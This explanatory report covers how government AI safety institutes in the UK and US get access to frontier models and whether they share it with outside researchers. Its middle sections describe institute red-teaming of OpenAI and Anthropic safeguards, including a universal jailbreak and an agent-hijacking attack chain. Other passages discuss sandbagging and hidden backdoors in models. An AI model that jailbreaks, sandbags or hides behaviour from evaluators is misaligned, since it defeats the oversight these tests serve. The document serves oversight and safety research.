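# Do government AI safety institutes pass model access on to outside researchers?

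## What the institutes are and what access to a model means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models. The United Kingdom set up the first in November 2023, the United States announced its own the same year, and Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea followed. The institutes work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers, the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sometimes let an institute test a model before they release it. Few others get this pre-deployment access. Outside researchers, such as university academics and the staff of non-profits, work for neither a developer nor an institute, and mostly have to wait for the public release. How much they gain from an institute's early access depends on how much the institute passes on and in what form.

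### Why governments wanted their own testers

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the reasoning. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In 2023, most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that had built them. Those companies followed no common standard, and no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results. Some questions, such as whether a model would help someone build a weapon, also require secret knowledge that only the state has.

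The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models. The institute took on evaluating models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academia and the public. It was not set up as a regulator, and it would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for a developer's decision to release one. Its access to models has depended on voluntary agreements from the start.

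The founding paper supported involving outside researchers but was vague about how. It said that academia and civil society too often have no part in the development of advanced AI, promised to help involve them, and suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" for information. Its promise to share covered only findings, and only where sharing was safe and appropriate. The closest it came to offering outsiders access to a model was proposing a panel of experts who would contribute to red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

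### New names and narrower missions

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, centred the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security all along. That is only partly right, because the 2023 paper listed weapons and cybercrime first among the institute's priorities but also included biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy. With the new focus, academics who study those last three subjects lost a likely partner.

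The American institute began under President Biden inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to a June 2025 Verge report, *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*, it signed memorandums of understanding (written statements of intent to cooperate, usually not legally binding) with OpenAI and Anthropic. That month the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made it industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. Its tasks included voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators, unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign models. The list of tasks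 names half a dozen government partners, from the Department of Defense to the intelligence agencies, but no universities.

Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. The centre so took its third name in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) already uses that name. The mission on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Much of the centre's published work still carries the 2025 name, and US CAISI remains the clearest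 label for it. The "US" distinguishes it from Canada's institute, which has the same initials.

The two bodies differ greatly in size. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. US CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also had no basis in statute that summer, when a House committee considered the issue. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to write the centre into law and authorize its funding. Funding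 affects openness because staff have to vet outside partners, prepare data for release and answer questions afterwards, and a small office has few people to spare for that.

### Degrees of access

"Access to a model" can mean anything from typing into a chat window to holding a copy of the model itself. Most people have limited access, through a chat product or an API, which lets their own software send prompts to the developer's servers and receive answers. This access comes with safeguards. The developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, screen prompts and answers.

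A tester with more privileges may get a version with weaker safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several forms of this: a "helpful-only" model that never went through harmlessness training, filters that the tester can switch off, snapshots from different points in training, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers). All of this still counts as black-box access, because the tester sees only the text that goes in and comes out, not what happens inside the model.

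Grey-box access opens some of the internal signals. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A tester who can read those probabilities can work out how likely the model is to give a particular answer, by adding up logarithms:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(token *t* | prompt, tokens before *t*)

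Token probabilities help most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only read outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (roughly 3 divided by the probability). A tester with token probabilities can calculate the chance of one exact wording in a single pass, but a dangerous answer usually has many wordings. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the tester's own data. Developers have a reason to be wary of sharing token probabilities because, as Charnock and colleagues note, a skilled outsider can use them to reconstruct parts of a model's design.

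White-box access gives a tester full access to a model's internals. The tester can read the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works), compute gradients (which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output), and train the model towards any objective. Anyone who holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can do all of this unsupervised. A developer can also allow it without giving the weights away, by offering white-box tools through an API or inviting testers to work on its premises.

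Depth is only one of three dimensions in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues. Another is information: what the developer discloses about training data, the set-up in which the model will run, its own internal tests and its safeguards. Time is the remaining one. None of them fully makes up for a lack of another. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for a tester who has read all the documentation. The paper combines the three dimensions into access levels:

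| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, training snapshots, chain of thought and filters that testers can switch off | Minimal: system prompt, broad training topics, brief assurances about internal tests, an outline of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings and detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
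| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and safety datasets | More than 20 business days |

The levels follow the wording of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatories should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code does not define. The 20 days also come from the code. The paper's range runs from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days, but its authors knew of no developer that had gone beyond 20. Actual test periods have been much shorter. In 2025, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

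So a government institute can get less time with a model than the lowest level requires, while its access meets a higher level in other respects. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and US CAISI several versions of their safeguards to attack, along with details of the safeguards' architecture and known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues count this as AL2. No external evaluator had yet tried white-box testing on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. Their paper is based on public documents up to January 2026, and they concede that private arrangements may differ.

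Short test periods also limit how much access even a willing institute could share. In three weeks or less, according to the paper, testers can usually find only the obvious problems, and have no time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. A university group would need clearance, accounts and a working set-up before it could begin. An institute that has only five days for its own testing would hardly have time to include one.

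### What public access leaves out

The difficulty predates most of the institutes' work. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) reported that developers now mostly kept their models' weights to themselves, partly for commercial reasons and partly from fear of misuse, and that outsiders had lost the means to do important safety research as a result. The paper considered a compromise called structured access, in which the developer gives researchers controlled use of a model through an interface. The aim was "minimal sufficient access", meaning enough for the particular study but as little as possible that would help dangerous capabilities spread. The paper distinguished sampling a model's outputs from inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it. Public products allow sampling and sometimes a restricted form of fine-tuning.

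A researcher who has only the released product faces several obstacles. The safeguards hide how capable the underlying model is. Request limits can keep a sample too small for sound statistics. Developers replace old versions, so another group may be unable to repeat the experiment a year later. Any findings also come too late to influence the decision to release the model.

A model that scores low on a test, however the questions are worded, may lack the skill or may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. A researcher using the public product can't tell which from the scores alone. Fine-tuning or a probe could help, but a chat window allows neither. If fine-tuning on a handful of worked examples raises the score sharply, the model probably had the skill already. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations to pick out a pattern that goes with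 deliberate failure. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have been the most useful for uncovering possible sandbagging, but only on open models, whose weights anyone can download. A doctoral student can run the probe experiment on an open model, but then has to guess whether the result holds for the closed models that more people worry about.

Researchers also want to use models as tools, not only study them. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, describes a possible "model access gap" between a developer's employees and everyone else, and argues that closing it would let outsiders put large amounts of AI labour into safety work. An academic doing this needs steady use of the strongest model for months, so a week of supervised testing would help little.

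### From developer to institute to outside researcher

The developer decides what model access an institute gets and for how long. The institute then decides whether to pass access, data or findings to people outside it (onward sharing), within the terms it has accepted from the developer. Some developers also deal directly with non-profit evaluators such as Apollo Research, but those arrangements are not evidence of how open the institutes are.

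An institute can work with or support outsiders in four ways. It can give grants, which UK AISI says total more than £15 million in its case. It can hire contractors, which are companies or organisations that build or run tests for it. It can do joint research, which in the United States often takes the form of a cooperative research and development agreement, like the one US CAISI has with OpenMined, a non-profit, according to NIST. And it can publish reports, guidance and software, such as Inspect, UK AISI's free toolkit for running evaluations. The type of arrangement does not by itself show whether outsiders get access to a model. A grant may provide only money, while a contract may give a company's staff access to an unreleased model.

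Sharing access to a model differs importantly from sharing only derived findings, meaning the results, methods, data and tools that an institute produces through its access. Suppose an institute's staff discover that certain prompts can bypass an unreleased model's safeguards. They could publish the success rate, describe the technique, or release the code they used. An outside researcher could then try the same technique on any model they can already access. That would be valuable, but the researcher still could not put a new question to the unreleased model or check whether the institute had interpreted its answers correctly.

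Derived findings can be incomplete. The data company Scale AI developed a chemistry test of 600 questions under a research agreement with US CAISI and ran it on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports accuracy of about 50 per cent in general and roughly 67 per cent for the best models. Scale withholds the test data to prevent future models from learning the answers in training, so an academic who doubts the scores cannot simply rerun the test.

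## How developers give the institutes access

The British and American institutes do most of their testing in private, but on 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how the two institutes had tested its safeguards. Together, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) give enough detail to follow a test from the agreement to the fixes.

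### One test, step by step

OpenAI began by signing voluntary agreements with both institutes, and it worked with US CAISI for more than a year. Anthropic started with consultations and expanded its cooperation until both institutes had access to its systems at several stages of development.

In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI had built against biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. Because a refusal from the finished product would not have shown which safeguard caused it, OpenAI provided helpful-only model variants and prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and it turned off some protections during the tests so that UK AISI could examine one component at a time. It also shared its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse.

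Anthropic did much the same with its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Both institutes tested several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection, from none to full, so the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. The unprotected versions also helped them measure capabilities and score how harmful an answer was.

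Neither company described how the institutes connected to the models, but both described privileges that no customer has. OpenAI built special configurations for the tests, let UK AISI read the chain of thought of its safety-monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic gave the testers its classifiers' scores in real time, so they could see how close a prompt was to the threshold for blocking, while ordinary users learn only whether it was blocked. Anthropic also told the testers which specific requests it prohibits.

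The work on OpenAI's safeguards continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases. This work took months, while UK AISI's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took less than a week. This is probably because a new model has to be tested before its release date, while a developer can keep improving the same safeguards across several models. OpenAI deliberately did not tie its safeguards work to any one launch.

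US CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release. Its staff found two new vulnerabilities that they at first thought were useless to an attacker. When they combined these with a method of hijacking AI agents, the attack succeeded about half the time. Any outside researcher could also have attacked the released product, but without what CAISI had learned from early access.

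The institutes reported what they found to the developers. OpenAI fixed US CAISI's two vulnerabilities within one business day. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded to different reports by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, or retraining its classifiers. UK AISI then attacked the strengthened system, and the process repeated. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but it redesigned the architecture of its safeguards after the testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests.

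By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a new universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account. Both companies' posts defend their own products, and neither includes before-and-after figures that would let a reader check the improvement. The institutes added little. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had received in-depth access, including non-public tools, and referred readers to the companies' posts for the rest. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same two weeks later. Academics who wanted to know what the two governments had found had to rely on the developers' descriptions.

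### The British agreements

UK AISI's access dates from the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where developers and governments reached a voluntary understanding on testing. The British government had already been asking companies about their practices. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces a letter of 5 October 2023 that covered nine areas of safety, including red teaming and evaluations.

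The understanding left the practical terms to each company and UK AISI. Dataconomy (2024) reported that OpenAI had made a deal with the institute in June 2024, and Anthropic mentions an agreement of its own. These agreements probably determine what UK AISI may see and do, but their texts are not public.

The public texts are three memorandums of understanding between developers and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which UK AISI is part of. They mostly cover economic growth, public services and science, and none is legally binding.

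Anthropic signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025, the day before Kyle renamed the institute. The two sides agreed to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum contains no promise of access to any model.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (21 July 2025) is more tentative. Cooperation "may include" a "new technical information sharing programme" with UK AISI and joint safety research. By that date, UK AISI had already been testing OpenAI's unreleased safeguards for about two months, with much deeper access than the memorandum describes. That access must have come under a different arrangement, and all three memorandums allow separate binding agreements.

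Google DeepMind went further on 11 December 2025. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), it agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It also agrees to share information about signs of faster AI progress, economic effects and new security risks, and to take part in joint research. The memorandum runs for 36 months. It does not define "priority", set a number of days, specify a type of model version or require access before release.

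Microsoft followed in May 2026 with an agreement on frontier safety research, including ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities. The company described the agreement in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

UK AISI's access has also depended on the US government. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but it had reportedly dropped that request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

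### The American agreements

US CAISI, under its earlier name, announced memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements provided for access to "major new models" before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in giving the companies feedback. The two institutes soon tested OpenAI's o1 together, which was released on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarised the results and linked to a technical report, so in that case outside researchers did get findings from the institutes themselves.

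Those first agreements no longer apply in their original form. On 5 May 2026 US CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continued under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Neither statement gives the date of the renegotiation or the clauses that changed. NIST has not published any of the five agreements, so only its announcements can be compared. The 2024 announcement centred on safety research, while the 2026 one puts national security first and includes tracking "the state of international AI competition" among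 the purposes.

The May 2026 agreements carried out the administration's July 2025 pledge to vet models for national security risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). They cover evaluation before release, testing afterwards, and research. By then US CAISI, a small office, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many took place before release, how long they lasted or which companies' models they covered, so the total doesn't show how much access the office had.

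Developers "frequently" supply US CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where an academic without a security clearance could not normally work, even if the developer had no objection. Staff from other agencies may join the evaluations and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that US CAISI convenes.

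Microsoft's work could be more useful to outsiders. Microsoft says it and NIST plan to develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing. If they release these, other researchers could apply them to models they can already access. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that tests for national security risks need expertise "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. That argument is strong when a test depends on secret intelligence about weapons, but weaker for jailbreaks, since Anthropic says its public bug bounty programmes, which pay people who find flaws, have brought in many varied reports from a wide pool of talent.

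### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump opened another route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities and a threshold on them.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, makes the decision. A model above the line becomes a "covered frontier model".
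3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together select the trusted partners who get the model early.

The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Tech Policy Press noted that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so the maximum under the order is barely longer than the 20 business days in the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues proposed. A developer could also offer far less than the maximum.

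The order does not name US CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and the commerce secretary has only a consulting role, through the head of NIST. The change could matter for outsiders because NIST, unlike the NSA, has long published its methods. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials had also told US CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the agencies carry out the order.

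The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time, but the government has kept it secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) described the tests as cybersecurity assessments that the government invites developers to take. Semafor reported that people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which were expected to include the confidentiality rules for any model the government receives. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing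 AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that outsiders could not tell which models it covers or who has access to it.

The order mentions researchers only once, when it directs the agencies to share their assessments of models' cyber capabilities "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This would give researchers findings from a classified process, but not access to the models.

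The order leaves open whether a university could become a trusted partner. The stated purpose of early access is secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, and elsewhere the order says that operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better tools. A university group that studies software vulnerabilities might qualify, while one that studies deception in models would find it harder to qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the lack of public criteria, without which no organisation can judge whether it qualifies. It also objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check on errors.

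### How voluntary the American system is

The agreements with US CAISI are formally voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models. Events over the next five weeks raised doubts about how voluntary the system is in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. By 8 July the administration had cleared the model for wide release.

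*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only, since any developer thinking of refusing a request has seen what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described a de facto preapproval system. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as continuing this administration's habit of governing through broad executive discretion.

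The evidence for this view is good on releases but weaker on testing. These events show the government delaying or withdrawing models, but not forcing a developer to submit one to US CAISI. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The law lets developers refuse a test, but a company that needs the government's goodwill to launch a product has a strong reason to agree, because refusing could now seriously harm its business.

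On 9 October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models (The Straits Times). Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had signed an accord with the White House in September, and in early December they accepted deadlines for it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to hold a compliance review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors may see a good deal, but each company will choose its own, and their access will not come through an institute.

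### Who the agreements name

Outside researchers have almost no place in these arrangements as testers of models:

| Arrangement | Who gets model access | Outside researchers and contractors | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing agreements with individual developers, after the 2023 summit | UK AISI | Unknown | No |
| UK–Anthropic MoU, February 2025 | No promise of access; research with UK AISI continues | Universities, as possible users of Anthropic's tools | Yes |
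| UK–OpenAI MoU, July 2025 | No promise of access; possible information sharing with UK AISI | No mention | Yes |
| UK–Google DeepMind MoU, December 2025 | UK AISI | UK scientists, as users of AI tools for science | Yes |
| US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | US CAISI | No mention in the announcement | No |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026, and the renegotiated earlier ones | US CAISI, with evaluators from across government | No mention in the announcement | No |
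| US executive order, June 2026 | Federal government, then "trusted partners" | Researchers, as possible recipients of assessments | Order yes, framework no |

Academics appear in the British memorandums only as users of AI. Under the UK government's memorandum with Google DeepMind, British scientists get priority access to systems such as AlphaGenome, which helps interpret DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. This access does not give safety researchers the right to examine an unreleased Gemini model.

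These documents provide for onward sharing only between governments. In April 2024 the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to develop tests together and to exchange information and expert staff, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, a later technology agreement with the British government, also includes "exchanging talent between the Institutes". Developers can accept, at least in some cases, more than one organisation working on an unreleased model. OpenAI did so with o1, but the second organisation was another government institute with its own agreement.

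Although the public documents do not mention sharing access with outside researchers, an unpublished agreement may allow an institute to bring in contractors or university partners, perhaps with the developer's consent each time. It may instead limit access to government employees. An academic who wants to propose a joint test has to ask the institute or the developer which applies.

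## What the institutes are not allowed to share

An institute that wants to help a university still has to withhold some information. It may have promised a developer to keep the information confidential, the law may protect it as a trade secret, or the government may have classified it. A developer can release the institute from its promise, but it cannot declassify a government document. The institute's staff may also withhold a finding that no contract or law protects if they decide it would help an attacker more than a researcher.

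### Promises to developers

Developers usually want a written confidentiality agreement before they give anyone access to an unreleased model. The agreement normally defines what counts as confidential, who may see it, what they may use it for and when the duty ends. For outsiders, the definition of what is confidential matters most. The institute can still publish its own measurements if the definition covers only what the developer hands over, such as the model and the design of its safeguards. But if it also covers what the institute learns by testing, the developer controls those findings too.

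The testing agreements are secret, so outsiders can't check which definition applies. The White House's executive order of June 2026 gives the best public indication of what developers can expect. It makes the government's early access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A limit on use could hurt researchers as much as a limit on disclosure, because it could stop government staff from running an academic's experiment on the model even if they shared only the result.

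In Britain even the list of tested models is confidential. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parallel Parliament also reproduces an answer from two months later, in which Narayan told Parliament that the full details of the agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were on the government's website. The website has the full details of the memorandums of understanding, but not of the separate testing agreements.

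The memorandums give little information about secrecy. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has the strongest promise of access but no clause on confidentiality or publication. Its only related requirement is that the two sides follow data-protection law when they share data. If Google DeepMind has a right to secrecy, it probably comes from a separate binding agreement.

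It is just as unclear whether developers may review results before an institute publishes them. A right of review can be limited to removing the developer's own secrets, or it can extend to blocking a whole report. In 2023 the UK government hoped that companies would let the institute carry out "unhindered safety evaluations and share the results, as appropriate", but it did not explain who would judge what was appropriate. NIST listed information-sharing among the purposes of the May 2026 agreements. It said this was meant to improve products and inform the government, and did not mention publication.

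The institutes' behaviour is mixed evidence of what they are allowed to share. They published a joint technical report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so at least one arrangement allowed it. In September 2025 they left it to OpenAI and Anthropic to describe the safeguard tests. That could be because the developers had a strong right of review, or because the institutes had too few staff to write a public report.

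### Trade secrets in American law

Anyone can request a US federal agency's documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency has to release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person or company. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's description of its unreleased safeguards would almost certainly qualify.

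Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person", and "person" does not include the federal government. When US CAISI's staff measure how often an attack succeeds, the exemption therefore protects their result only if it would reveal something the developer supplied. An agency also has to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected parts, so in principle a researcher could receive a table of success rates with the description of the safeguards blacked out.

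Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold a document but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, however, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets or other confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. Courts have treated the two laws as covering much the same material, so officials have almost no discretion to share anything that falls under Exemption 4, and a strong personal reason to be careful in borderline cases. The prohibition covers informal emails to professors as well as formal replies.

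Developers can also object to releases under FOIA. A 1987 executive order generally requires an agency considering releasing a company's confidential material to notify the company and consider its objections. The company can then sue to stop the release. This right of review covers only the company's own information, and the agency decides whether to release it.

### Whether the developer agreements are CRADAs

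A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) would protect developers further. It lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, equipment and other resources, although the laboratory may not pay the partner. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the laboratory may not disclose confidential business information obtained from the partner. It may also withhold the results of the joint work for up to five years after producing them, if they would have counted as confidential business information had the partner supplied them. If government staff measured a success rate in 2026, for example, the laboratory might be able to keep it secret until 2031. A CRADA could thus protect results that Exemption 4 does not cover.

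The current developer agreements are probably not CRADAs, though the evidence doesn't settle it. NIST called the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memorandums of understanding, and a spokesperson used the same term for the updated versions in May 2026. For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST used only the word "agreements". When US CAISI signs a CRADA, it tends to use the name. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) of the partnership with OpenMined uses the term in its title, and FedScoop reports that the February 2025 partnership with Scale AI is also a CRADA.

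But the statute defines a CRADA by what each side contributes, so an agreement with another title could still be one. Only the text of the agreements would settle the question, and the government has become less open about them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three newest agreements.

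### Information law in the United Kingdom

The British law has the same name, the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and UK AISI comes under it as part of DSIT. Four of its exemptions matter most here:

- **Section 23** covers information that came from, or relates to, the intelligence agencies and certain other security bodies. DSIT does not have to weigh the public interest before refusing.
- **Section 24** covers other information that DSIT needs to withhold to safeguard national security. DSIT has to weigh the public interest, but a minister can certify that national security requires the exemption, and a requester can challenge the certificate only before a tribunal.
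- **Section 41** covers information that DSIT obtained from someone else, if that person could successfully sue for breach of confidence over its release. There is no separate public-interest test, although a court would consider the public interest in deciding such a case.
- **Section 43** covers trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. DSIT has to weigh the public interest.

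Section 41 protects a developer's documents better than it protects the agreement itself. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council, a tribunal decided that a contract a public body had negotiated was not information "obtained" from the other party. To withhold a testing agreement, DSIT would therefore probably have to argue that publishing it would harm commercial interests or national security and, in most cases, that this harm outweighed the public's interest in the terms. DSIT might also be able to withhold test results under section 22A, which covers ongoing research that someone intends to publish, where early release would do damage.

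Two requests on related subjects give some idea of how DSIT responds. In September 2024 a requester asked how the institute had chosen the guests for an invitation-only conference in San Francisco and what the event would cost. DSIT answered within a week and released part of the information (DSIT, *Response*, 2024). A later request asked what the memorandum with OpenAI had achieved. The company Valliance took the reply to mean that no trials had happened, according to IT Brief UK. Neither requester asked for a testing agreement, which would be a much harder test of the law. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) also waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting with UK AISI that it had requested in July.

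### Classification

A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may then see it, and they may not publish it. Under American rules, officials can classify only information under the government's control, and they can't classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. The government's test results for a model can be classified, but testing the model doesn't make the developer's own knowledge of it classified. So a developer could publish its own measurement of a model's hacking ability while US CAISI had to withhold a better one.

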